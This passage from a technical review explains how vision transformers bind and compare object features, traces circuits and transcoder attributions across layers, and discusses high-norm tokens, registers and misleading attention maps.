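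On ColorShape and in Michalkiewicz's artificial scenes, much of the binding information is lost when the network or the probe combines the patch tokens into one vector. Both studies used tokens from the last layer, so neither shows how the pairings develop across layers. However, Huang and colleagues proved that a layer cannot add information about the scene, because it computes its output from the previous layer's output alone. If the final patch tokens contain at least 92.2 percent of the binding information, the tokens of every earlier layer, taken together, contain at least as much, though perhaps in a form that is harder to read.

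This limit doesn't apply to [CLS] on its own, because [CLS] can gain information from the patches at every layer. It may never take in the missing pairings, or it may take them in and overwrite them later. Probing [CLS] for pairings at every layer would help to show which happens, since the probe's score should rise and then fall if the pairings are overwritten.

Information in patch tokens can also become harder to decode before any pooling. In the large version of BLIP, Khajuria and colleagues could identify the secondary object from its own patch tokens with an accuracy of 0.87 at layer 20, but only 0.73 at layer 23. Selecting the right patches would not fully make up for this drop.

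CLIP compares each caption with a single image vector, so a pairing of attribute and object that exists only in the patch tokens cannot affect the match. A vision-language model that receives all the patch tokens could use the pairing, though such models still assign attributes to the wrong objects in their answers. Huang's team acknowledges that its probes may find information that the model's own readout cannot access.

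## Tracing and altering the computation between layers

A probe can show that a layer contains a property, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers change an activation and see how the output changes, as Li and colleagues did when they shuffled the IsSameObject component between patches.

### Ablation, patching and circuit tracing

In an ablation, the researcher removes the output of one part of the network, such as an attention head or a feature, usually by replacing it with zero or its average over many images. If accuracy falls, the network's answers depended on something in that output, but the ablation does not show what, since a head may carry both colour and position.

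In activation patching, a more specific method, the researcher runs the network on two images that differ in one respect, such as a red square and a blue square. She then copies an activation from the blue-square run into the red-square run and lets the red-square run continue. If the output changes to the one for the blue square, the copied activation carries the colour information that determines the output.

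Researchers use circuit tracing to find chains of such influences from early features to the output. A ViT has too many pairs of components to test one by one, so they usually estimate the influences from gradients and then check the resulting circuit by ablation.

The main risk in all three methods is that the altered activation may be one the model never produces. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 4 for cats and 6 for dogs, and a later hidden unit computes $\max(0,\,3-x)$ from this value, so it always outputs 0. Replacing the head's output with zero makes the unit output 3, and accuracy may fall because of a signal that is absent in normal processing. Replacing it with the average, 5, keeps the unit at 0, but no image produces a 5. Patching a 6 from a dog image into a cat image's activation is safer, but the rest of the activation still comes from the cat image, and the model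 may never produce that combination either.

An ablation can also miss a feature that matters. If a "zebra" unit computes $\min(1,\,\text{stripes}+\text{mane})$ and both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1. The gradient with respect to each input is also zero, so a circuit traced from gradients would omit both.

### Same or different?

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied how ViTs compare two objects. They fine-tuned each model on one of two tasks:

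- In the discrimination task, an image contains two simple objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. The model has to answer "same" if both shape and colour match, and "different" otherwise.
- In the relational match-to-sample task, an image contains two pairs of objects. The model has to decide whether the pairs show the same relation. Two matching squares and two matching circles count as "same", and so do two pairs that each contain different objects.

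Each object occupied exactly one or four patches, depending on the patch size, so the model did not have to work out where objects begin and end. CLIP and DINOv2 models reached at least 97 percent accuracy on new images in both tasks.

To see when information moves between objects, Lepori's team measured where each head attends from an object's patches. In CLIP ViT-B/16, heads that attend within an object dominate the first half of the network, and attention within objects peaks at layer 3. Attention to the other object in the pair peaks at layer 6 in the discrimination task and layer 5 in the matching task. In the matching task, attention between the two pairs peaks next. After layer 6, the objects' patches attend almost entirely to the background, and the team suspects that the network continues its computation in a few background tokens.

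The two phases are called a perceptual stage and a relational stage. DINOv2 and a ViT pretrained on ImageNet labels also showed this order. However, a ViT trained on the discrimination task from random weights had almost no heads whose attention stayed within an object, and DINO showed no clear sequence on the matching task. Training on the task alone therefore does not produce the two stages, and not every kind of pretraining does either.

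These 2024 results come from models fine-tuned for 200 passes through 6,400 artificial images, and an ordinary pretrained ViT may not compare objects in this way. Tartaglini and Lepori later found the heads that follow outlines mostly in the first four layers, which gives some support for the first stage.

### Swapping a colour or a shape

Attention patterns show where information could flow, but not what it is. Lepori and colleagues therefore searched for a part of the residual stream that holds only colour and another that holds only shape. Their method learns a rotation $R$ of the activation space and a mask $M$ that selects some of the rotated coordinates. Written as one formula, the intervention replaces those coordinates with their values from another image:

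$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + R^\top M R\,(x_{\text{source}}-x_{\text{base}})$$

Training adjusts $R$ and $M$ until the swap changes the model's answer as changing the object's colour would. For instance, if the base image shows a red square and a blue square, giving the blue square the colour component of a red object should switch the model's answer from "different" to "same".

In the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, the researchers could swap colour without disturbing shape, and vice versa. In CLIP, swaps in the objects' tokens at layer 5 or later worked no better than chance, presumably because the network has already compared the objects, so changing their colours no longer affects the answer.

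Because the method searches for a subspace that produces the desired answer, it may find one that the network does not normally use. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this criticism. They applied the method only to the residual stream and added a control experiment. They also inserted made-up colours and shapes. The comparison worked best when these were sums of two real colour or shape components, less well when they were blends of two, and failed when they were random vectors. The network has therefore not just memorised which of the 16 colours match. But the failure with random vectors is hard to interpret, because no image would produce them.

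The matching task illustrates the difference between a probe reading a property and the model using it. From layer 5 to the end of the network, a linear probe could accurately tell whether a pair's objects were the same or different. Lepori's team then added the probe's "different" direction to pairs of identical objects, and its "same" direction to pairs of different ones. At layer 5, this reliably made the model behave as if the pair's relation had changed. In later layers it mostly did not, although the probe worked as well as before. Adding the direction that matched the pair had little effect at any layer.

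### Failure at either stage

A mistake at either stage can make the answer wrong. Suppose a token stores colour and shape only as a sum, with red and square each worth 1 and blue and circle each worth 2. A red circle and a blue square then both have the value 3, so even a perfect comparison can't distinguish them. Alternatively, the tokens may hold the right colours and shapes, but no attention head combines information from the two objects.

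The matching task is more sensitive to errors because its answer depends on two judgements. The answer is wrong if exactly one judgement is wrong, since two errors cancel out. If each judgement is right with probability 0.9 and the errors are independent, the answer is right with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$.

Lepori and colleagues tested the two stages by adding training losses to help untrained ViTs learn them. One loss trained the network to store shape and colour in separate halves of each token at layer 3. The other trained heads to attend first within objects, then within pairs and, in the matching task, between pairs. The training images included only some combinations of shape and colour, and the last column gives accuracy on the unseen combinations.

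| Task | Extra loss | Training images | New images | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | None | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Discrimination | Separate colour and shape | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Discrimination | Order of attention | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Matching | None | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Matching | Separate colour and shape | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Matching | Order of attention | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
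| Matching | Both | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either loss was enough for the simpler task, but the matching task required both. With only the attention loss, the network seems to have memorised some of the training images, since it did no better than guessing on new ones. Even with both losses, accuracy was 17 points lower on new combinations of colour and shape, so the network had not fully learned to treat colour and shape as independent.

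The experiment shows that help with either the perceptual or the comparison stage can enable an untrained network to succeed, but not which stage fails in a given pretrained model. Patching correct object tokens into a failing model could identify the stage. If the model's answers improve, the perceptual stage is failing; otherwise, the comparison stage is failing.

### From attention to a circuit of features

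Lepori's interventions test hypotheses that the researchers chose in advance. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the source of the catalogue of 6,600 features, also proposes a way to find the important features automatically. Its circuits link sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream from one layer to the next. Each link measures how strongly one feature influences another through everything between them, without representing attention heads or feed-forward networks separately.

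Let $u$ be a feature's activation at one layer, $u'$ its median over the dataset, $d$ a feature in the next layer, and $m$ the score of the target class minus the average score of all classes. The strength of the link is

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

For example, suppose $u$ is 3 and its median is 1. If $d$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of $u$, and the class score rises by 2 for each unit of $d$, the link's estimated contribution to the class score is $(3-1)\times0.5\times2=2$ points. Like any estimate from gradients, this assumes that the effect stays proportional as $u$ goes from 1 to 3.

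The search starts at the last layer and selects the $k$ features with the greatest effect on the class score. It then selects the $k$ features in the previous layer most strongly linked to those, and so on back to the first layer. Averaging each feature over all tokens makes the calculation about 200 times faster, reducing it to a few seconds per image. The method also corrects the gradients, which are noisy in ViTs.

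To test a circuit, they set every feature outside it to its median and measured how much of the class score survived:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

The table gives average results for 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Circuit made of | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
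| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The same search finds much better circuits among features than among neurons, which supports the use of sparse autoencoders. But these percentages are averages over many circuit sizes. The circuits in the paper's diagrams have only three features per layer, or a few dozen in all, and the paper does not report how faithful circuits of that size are.

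Removing a selected circuit from the supervised ViT eliminated 99.6 percent of the class score on the same kind of average, but removing random features also eliminated 78.1 percent. Most large changes of any kind therefore lower the score sharply. To test the links between layers, the researchers removed a circuit's features at one layer and measured how much its features in later layers weakened. They weakened by an average of 54.5 percent in the supervised ViT, compared with 35.6 percent for random circuits.

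### How a ViT recognises a Granny Smith

One of the circuits shows how the supervised ViT-B/16 classifies a photograph of a Granny Smith apple.

1. In layers 0 to 5, the most important features respond mainly to the colour green.
2. At layer 6, features for round shapes appear.
3. By layer 8, these have developed into features for round fruits.
4. At layer 9, a feature appears that responds only to Granny Smiths, and so combines colour and shape.
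5. The later layers keep this feature, and it has the greatest effect on the classification.

Many strongly linked features in neighbouring layers also point in similar directions, as one would expect if the residual stream simply carried them forward.

Other circuits show how simpler features form. A detector for the upper half of a curve starts from colour contrasts at layer 0, which form a line detector at layer 1 and a curve detector at layer 2. Curves and lines then combine at layer 3. The researchers point out that InceptionV1, a convolutional network, builds curve detectors in much the same way. In another circuit, detectors for narrow regions of the image combine into one for a broader region, which helps a layer-3 feature detect the left side of an object.

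Averaging over tokens limits what these circuits can show about binding. The Granny Smith circuit shows that the network combines green and round, but not whether it requires them to occur in the same place. A photograph of a red apple beside a green pear would test this. If the Granny Smith feature responds, the network has attached the pear's colour to the apple.

The researchers did find and correct a related error. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and the circuit for that class combined features for graffiti, containers and wheels. For each of seven classes with a known misleading cue like graffiti, the researchers found the cue's feature in the circuit of a single image and removed that feature from the network.

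They then measured how well the class score separated images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue. Removing the feature raised this measure from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848. A method that analyses all the training images of a class scored 0.917. The removal experiment is stronger evidence than the circuit diagrams, because removing one feature reduced one specific mistake with little effect on the network's other performance.

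### Splitting a layer's output by source

A circuit of residual features includes attention only indirectly and tells us little about what each feed-forward network does. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates a feed-forward network, using its input to predict its output. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained transcoders that can also draw on earlier layers. At each layer $i$, an encoder turns the input of the feed-forward network into a sparse code $z_i$. The prediction for layer $j$ is then a sum over that layer and all earlier ones:

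$$\hat{y}_j=c_0+c_1+\dots+c_j,\qquad c_i=z_i\,M_{ij}$$

Here $c_i$ is the contribution of layer $i$, and $M_{ij}$ is a learned matrix.

Because the prediction is a sum, each layer's share of it can be calculated:

$$\text{share}_i=\frac{c_i\cdot\hat{y}_j}{\lVert\hat{y}_j\rVert^2}$$

The shares add up to one, and a negative share means that a layer's contribution points away from the total. For example, if one layer contributes $(3,2)$ and another contributes $(1,-2)$, the prediction is $(4,0)$. Their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the second components, 2 and −2, cancel.

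Chatzoudis's team trained the transcoders on CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, then replaced the original feed-forward networks with them, leaving attention unchanged. Errors in one layer could therefore affect all later ones. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, for the version that keeps the 128 largest positive entries of each code.

| What the transcoders replace | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
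|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| [CLS] only, all layers | 80.9% | 84.0% |
| All tokens, layers 7 to 11 | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| All tokens, layers 3 to 11 | 75.4% | 82.6% |
| All tokens, layers 0 to 11 | 68.9% | 80.9% |

The replacement works well for [CLS] and for the later layers, but errors in the early processing of patches add up. It can also change individual predictions while barely affecting accuracy. The supplement to *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports that, for ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, replacing the patches' feed-forward networks in layers 7 to 11 changed accuracy by only 0.05 points but altered 15 percent of the predictions. Replacing them only in layers 10 and 11 altered 2.5 percent.

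### Which layers get the credit?

Most of the attribution for a layer's output went to that layer for patch tokens, but was spread widely over earlier layers for [CLS]. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that patch tokens are refined mostly within each layer, while [CLS] collects information from many layers.

The team also trained ordinary transcoders, which can use only their own layer's input and so give each layer all the credit for its own output. Replacing all of [CLS]'s feed-forward steps with these gave 80.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet-100, nearly the same as the cross-layer version. Two very different divisions of credit can therefore produce almost the same accuracy. The residual stream carries much of its content from layer to layer, so the cross-layer transcoder can often read the same information at several depths, and its training determines which depth it uses.

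To test the shares, the researchers ranked the source layers separately for each image and removed contributions to the last feed-forward output. On ImageNet-100, removing the top-ranked layer's contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5 to 74.9 percent, while keeping only the four top-ranked layers' contributions, out of twelve, left it at 80.6 percent. The paper concludes that a few layers largely determine the final representation.

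The other datasets support this less clearly. On CIFAR-100, the full reconstruction scored 61.3 percent. Keeping four layers scored 60.0 percent, little better than the 59.7 percent from removing the top layer. On COCO, neither change lowered the score by more than 0.3 points, although removing the top layer shifted the predicted probabilities about ten times as much as keeping four layers.

Removing a contribution can also produce an output that never occurs in the intact model. In the example above, removing the second layer changes the prediction to $(3,2)$, and the 2 that this layer used to cancel now reaches the rest of the network. Some of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-100 may come from such uncancelled values. The test also changes only the last feed-forward output and leaves in place everything that earlier layers added directly to the residual stream. Removing that output entirely,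 as a comparison, would show how much of the accuracy depends on it.

### The same pieces, a different animal

To recognise a whole shape, a network has to combine parts according to their arrangement. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built a test in which arrangement is nearly the only cue. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model's configural shape score is the percentage of these image pairs in which it classifies both images correctly.

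With nine animals, guessing scores about 1.2 percent. A network that ignored arrangement entirely would label both images the same and score zero. Local cues are not perfectly matched between the two images, because cropping trims different pieces in each and new patterns appear where pieces meet. But these cues evidently help very little, since BagNets, which use only small regions of an image, scored between 1.4 and 5.5 percent.

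Doshi's team tested 86 models. A supervised ViT-B/16 scored 23.6 percent and a SigLIP ViT-B/16 scored 77.8 percent, although their ImageNet accuracies were similar (76.4 and 75.0 percent). DINOv2-B/14 scored 61.1 percent. The test has only 72 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are much larger. The supervised model's low score fits Dosovitskiy's finding that a ViT can learn to classify ImageNet fairly well without position embeddings.

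In a second analysis, the team measured how similarly a network represents two images with the same pieces, and compared this with two images of the same animal made from different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, shared pieces affected similarity most in the early layers. The animal began to have an effect just past the middle, and by the last layers shared pieces had none. In a ResNet-50, which scored 16.7 percent, shared pieces affected similarity most throughout.

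### Blocking distant attention

To find out which layers combine the pieces, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one block of DINOv2-B/14 at a time. They let each patch attend either only to patches within one or two steps of itself or only to patches farther away. [CLS] could always attend to everything.

Letting patches attend only to their neighbours sharply lowered the shape score in the middle blocks and lowered it less in early and late ones. Blocking attention to neighbours had little or no effect in any block. In the supervised ViT-B/16, removing distant attention lowered the score less, but the score also started lower and could not fall as far.

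The first condition blocks nearly all the patches and the second blocks very few. DINOv2 divides these images into 256 patches, and only 5 of them, including the patch itself, are within one step of a given patch, and 13 are within two. Letting each patch attend to 13 patches chosen at random across the image would show whether distance matters or only the number of patches. The comparison between layers is more reliable because the restriction is the same in every layer.

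In the Vision Sciences Society abstract *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) combine this result with an analysis of position. They report that models with high shape scores keep the layout of positions intact into deeper layers, while context from distant patches changes what each patch represents. They call the middle blocks causally indispensable because removing contextual influence there makes the shape score collapse.

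The evidence about context comes from changing the network, so it is stronger than the evidence about position, which is a correlation. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* presents that correlation in detail for DINOv2 and one supervised ViT. DINOv2 might keep its map of positions and recognise whole shapes for separate reasons. One could test this by flattening the map in DINOv2's middle layers, leaving the content of the patches unchanged, and measuring the shape score again.

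Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026), in *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers*, altered only the nose in images of faces and recorded how the tokens of all patches changed. This separates the change at the nose from the changes it causes in other patches. The changes in the other patches were enough to shift the identity represented by ViTs trained to recognise faces, but not by ViTs trained on objects. The effect was much weaker for upside-down faces. In a face-trained ViT, the token for a cheek patch thus carries some information about the nose, which helps to identify the person. In a scene with two objects, the same kind of exchange between tokens could give one object's token a property of the other object.

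### Comparing the evidence on the middle layers

Lepori's results and Doshi's anagram experiment both suggest that exchange between distant patches matters most around the middle of a 12-layer ViT. Lepori's team found that attention between objects peaks at layer 5 or 6, and that changes to the objects' colours stop working at about the same point. Doshi's team blocked the exchange and found that performance fell.

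The transcoder results are compatible with this, even though they attribute most of a patch's processing to its own layer. A transcoder reads its input after that layer's attention step, so anything a patch has just received from the other side of the image counts as that layer's contribution. The successful replacement of layers 7 to 11 is also compatible with the other results, because it left attention in place.

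In the Granny Smith circuit, colour and shape are combined at layer 9, later than the comparison between objects that Lepori found. Both results could be right, since a network can compare two objects without classifying either. The circuit also comes from a supervised classifier and the comparison from a fine-tuned CLIP, and layer numbers need not correspond across models.

Attention between distant patches lets the network recognise that 16 pieces form a wolf, but it could also carry one object's colour into another's token. To test this, one could take scenes with several coloured shapes, restrict attention in the middle blocks to patches of the same object, and use Huang's probes to measure how well each object's colour and shape can be decoded from its own tokens. If colour-shape pairings became easier to decode while the network got worse at recognising arrangements, the same middle-layer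 attention would be responsible for both recognising arrangements and mixing features between objects.

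## Patch tokens that stop describing their own patch

A patch token usually takes in context from the rest of the image and still describes its own patch, at least until the last layers. In many models, however, a few patch tokens lose much of their local content and carry information about the whole image instead. Their vectors are much longer than those of other tokens, so researchers call them high-norm tokens, or outliers.

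### Where high-norm tokens appear

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found these tokens while investigating why LOST worked well with DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2. LOST finds objects without labels by comparing patch features, and the feature maps of DINOv2 contained isolated outliers, often on plain background. In the 40-layer DINOv2-Giant, most patch tokens have a norm (the length of the vector) below 100 at the output, while 2.37 percent have a norm above 150, or about six tokens in an image of 256 patches.

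The outliers separate from the other tokens at about layer 15, and they appear only after the first third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest (Large, Huge and Giant) have them. The original DINO has none. DeiT-III, a supervised ViT, and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, have them even at Base size. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the study and found at least as many outliers in OpenCLIP-Base as in the much larger OpenCLIP-Huge, so the number does not simply grow with model size.

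Darcet's team compared each patch with its four neighbours straight after the embedding step, before any layer had run. Patches that later became outliers were unusually similar to their neighbours, as patches of sky or wall are. They were also more common near the image border, where photographs tend to show background. Position embeddings had an influence as well as image content. In the official DINOv2, outliers were more common in certain columns of the image, and the team traced this striped pattern to the way the training code resizes those embeddings.

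### Local content lost, global content gained

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens from DINOv2-Giant. Some probes predicted the position or pixels of the token's patch, and others predicted the class of the whole image.

| Probe | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Average distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
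| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Model of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

The aircraft and car results are the best evidence that high-norm tokens hold global content. ImageNet results are weaker evidence because even an ordinary patch token predicts the class about two thirds of the time, much as Ghiasi's and Vilas's teams found in supervised models. Identifying an aircraft model requires details of the wings, engines and tail, which a patch of sky does not show. If a high-norm token on that patch identifies the aircraft, it must have received those details from elsewhere in the image.

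Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed the pattern in DINOv2-Giant, where the loss of position information was even larger, with 45.5 percent accuracy for ordinary tokens and 7.6 percent for outliers. Other models fit the pattern less well. In OpenCLIP-Base, the outliers were worse than ordinary tokens for reconstructing pixels and better for naming the class, but slightly better for predicting exact position. In PVT, a ViT that lowers its resolution from stage to stage, the outliers gave perfect accuracy on position. A high norm alone therefore does not prove that a token has lost its local content.

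Darcet's and Baxevanakis's teams both found no distinct outliers in DINOv2-Small. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), Varma, Rufail and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on layer 8 of this model and concluded that outliers are a "texture sink" that mainly represents textures and backgrounds. But the tokens they selected, the 2.37 percent with the largest norms, are probably ordinary tokens that describe their own textured patches.

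### Adding registers

Darcet's team proposed that large, well-trained models recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store global information. If so, a model with other places to store that information should not need to reuse patch tokens. The team added registers, which are extra tokens that start as learned vectors with no information from the image. Registers pass through every layer, as [CLS] does, and are discarded at the output.

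The high-norm patch tokens disappeared when DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III were trained with registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. The paper uses four, which add less than 2 percent to the computation.

Probes suggest that the register takes over the outliers' role. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a probe on an outlier identified the aircraft in 73.3 percent of images. In a model with one register, a probe on the register did so in 71.1 percent. Probes identified the positions of the remaining patch tokens with similar accuracy in models without registers (66.3 percent) and with four (65.8 percent).

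### The neurons that produce the high norms

Retraining a large model is expensive, so Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the cause of the high norms in models that were already trained. The norms jump after the feed-forward network of layer 6 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and of layer 17 in DINOv2-Large. In these networks, fewer than 10 hidden units in OpenCLIP and fewer than 25 in DINOv2 have very high activations at the outlier tokens. Jiang and colleagues call these units register neurons.

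To test whether these neurons cause the outliers, they ran the network on an image and intervened in three steps.

1. For each register neuron, they found its highest activation on any token.
2. They copied this value to a token of their choice.
3. They set the neuron to zero on every other token.

The outlier and the strong attention from [CLS] both moved to the chosen token. The same intervention on random neurons had little effect, even when those neurons were given the register neurons' high activations. The high norm therefore depends on what the register neurons in particular write into the residual stream.

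The team then added an extra token, called a "test-time register", which was set to zero at the input and never trained, and moved the outliers from the image patches to it. A linear probe on this token classified ImageNet images with 84.5 percent accuracy, the same as a probe on an original outlier. A probe on a token from the centre of the image reached 73.3 percent. When the researchers set the register neurons to zero instead of moving their activations to the new token, OpenCLIP's accuracy dropped by about 20 percent. The network evidently needs the outliers, but they don't have to be on image patches.

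Lepori's team suspects that a fine-tuned CLIP of the same size continues its computation in a few background tokens after layer 6. The depth at which the jump occurs in OpenCLIP also fits this idea.

### Storage or a constant bias?

Another explanation for outliers is that the softmax forces a head to attend to something even when no token has useful information for it. A token with a strong key and a value near zero can absorb this attention while adding almost nothing to the head's output. Language models have such "attention sinks", often at the first word. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a view in which the large activations act as a necessary bias that hardly changes between inputs.

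Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found apparent support for this view and then showed why it misleads. In DINOv2-Giant with registers, the register with the highest norm has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images. But a few huge entries dominate the measure. Take two tokens with 1,024 entries. Both have 100 and −100 in the same two places, and unrelated values of about 1 everywhere else. Their cosine similarity is roughly

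$$\frac{100^2+100^2}{100^2+100^2+1022}\approx0.95$$

although 1,022 of the entries have nothing in common. Lappe and Giese found that layer normalisation scales the huge entries down before attention reads the token, which leaves room for the smaller, image-dependent ones to matter.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Jiang's team replaced the four trained registers of DINOv2-Large with a single artificial token built from their largest entries. The updates to the other tokens then had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with the original updates. Holding large activations therefore accounts for much of what registers do in that layer, but the probes for aircraft show that registers also store information about the particular image.

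### When [CLS] stops relying on the last patches

People often explain a ViT's output with an attention map, which shows how strongly [CLS] attends to each patch in the last layer. The map is a good explanation only if [CLS] actually builds its output from those patches. Leaving out its attention to itself, the output of the last attention step is

$$o_{\text{CLS}}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}}a_i v_i+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}}a_j v_j+o_{\text{prev}}$$

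where $a$ is an attention weight, $v$ a value vector and $o_{\text{prev}}$ the [CLS] vector from the previous layer, which the skip connection adds. Only the first sum appears in the map.

Lappe and Giese measured these contributions in the four published sizes of DINOv2: Small (21 million parameters), Base (86 million), Large (300 million) and Giant (1.1 billion). In the versions with registers, [CLS] attends mostly to patches in Small and Base, and more to registers in Large and Giant. In Giant, the split varies greatly between images, and for some images [CLS] barely attends to the patches.

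They then let the last layer attend only to patches or only to registers, and used CKA to compare each result with the normal output, leaving out the skip connection. In Small and Base, patches alone reproduced the normal arrangement of images almost perfectly. The match broke down as the models grew, and in Giant the registers alone gave the closer match. A classifier trained on the normal output also did poorly on the patch-only output of Large and Giant. This test is a little unfair because the classifier wasn't trained on patch-only outputs, but CKA needs no training and gave the same pattern.

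Removing registers does not solve the problem. In the original DINOv2-Giant, the skip connection contributes far more to the final [CLS] vector than the patches do. The [CLS] vector gradually approaches its final form over many layers, while in the three smaller models it changes abruptly at the last layer. Lappe and Giese suggest that very large models form most of the global representation early and use the last layer for small corrections.

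### Clean attention maps can still mislead

Suppose [CLS] gives 90 percent of its attention to registers, 6 percent to the patches of a bird and 4 percent to all other patches. A map that shows only patches, rescaled to add up to 100 percent, assigns 60 percent to the bird. It looks the same as a map from a model in which [CLS] attends only to patches. In one example from DINOv2-Giant with registers, the map looked clean, but the cosine similarity between the patches' contribution and the full attention output was −0.0092, so the two were practically unrelated. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is not this large for every image.

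Attention in earlier layers collected the information in the registers from the image patches, so a last-layer map can't show which patches supplied it.

Strong spots in the attention map also do not always coincide with high norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues found such spots in DINOv2-Large where the output tokens had normal norms, and they recommend treating the two as separate phenomena. Jiang's measurements suggest that the two are linked in this model, because the highest norms shrink in the last layer and the last attention step uses the tokens before they shrink.

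Attention maps of vision-language models have a similar weakness. According to *Mind the Spike* (2026), some of their attention sinks are high-norm tokens passed on from the ViT, while others arise in the language part of the model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in models with full attention, removing a visual sink shifts its attention to a sink in the text instead of to the relevant object. This changes the attention map but leaves the model's answers nearly the same.

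### Tasks that suffer and tasks that don't

Jiang's team compared DINOv2-Large without registers, a version trained with four registers, and the original model with one register added at test time. Higher is better for every score except depth error.

| Task | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet images | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Segmenting scenes (ADE20K) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
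| Depth error (NYU Depth V2) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Finding an object with LOST (VOC 2007) | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |
| Overlap of attention map and object | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

High-norm tokens hardly affect classification, because the network can still use the global information in them. They lower segmentation scores by about one point, which is plausible if only around 2 percent of tokens have lost their local content and a trained classifier labels the rest correctly.

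Outliers do the most harm when the task is finding objects without labels. LOST, a method for this task, links patches with similar features and starts from the patch with the fewest links, assuming that background patches resemble many others. An outlier in the sky may also have few links, in which case LOST can start there instead of on an object. Trained registers also raised DeiT-III's score on this task from 11.7 to 27.1 percent, but lowered OpenCLIP's from 38.8 to 37.1. For OpenCLIP, Darcet's team ran LOST on the value vectors of the attention heads, where the outliers are hardly visible.

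The last row doesn't show clearly whether trained registers help. The model with registers had less overlap between its attention map and the object, but a higher share of correctly labelled pixels (91.4 percent, compared with 87.6 percent without registers). The two models also come from separate training runs, so the registers may not be the only cause of these differences.

### Global content without high norms

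Registers remove the high norms, but global content can spread through patch tokens even without high norms. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) checked whether the patch token most similar to [CLS] in each image lay inside the box around the labelled object. It did in 68.4 percent of images for a ResNet (using the average of all positions in place of [CLS]), but in only 42.7 percent for a supervised ViT. Adding registers removed the ViT's high norms, but the score barely changed, at 41.5 percent. The original DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, scored 45.3 percent.

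When Shi and colleagues blacked out the half of the patches most similar to [CLS], ImageNet accuracy did not fall. The model therefore did not need the content of those patches to name the object, and their tokens had probably received the class information from elsewhere. Shi and colleagues call this "lazy aggregation" and attribute it to the combination of image-level labels and unrestricted attention. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small raised the score from 50.1 to 59.8 percent but lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 percent.

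The score measures only resemblance to [CLS]. An object's tokens may resemble it less because they have kept more local detail, which would be an advantage for many tasks.

DINOv3 has a related problem. During long training, its patch tokens grow more similar to [CLS] and segmentation gets worse, even though the model has four registers and Siméoni reports that patch-token norms stay stable throughout training. The finished model uses Gram anchoring to counter this. Its segmentation improves smoothly through the layers, while depth estimation, tracking and 3D matching peak around layer 32 of 40. *DINOv3* treats the loss of locality and the high-norm outliers as separate problems, and registers solve only the second.

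### Sensible reuse or misintegration?

High-norm tokens look more like a sensible use of space within the network than a mistake. A patch of sky adds little to what its neighbours already show, so its token can store other information, and the network becomes considerably less accurate when that information is lost.

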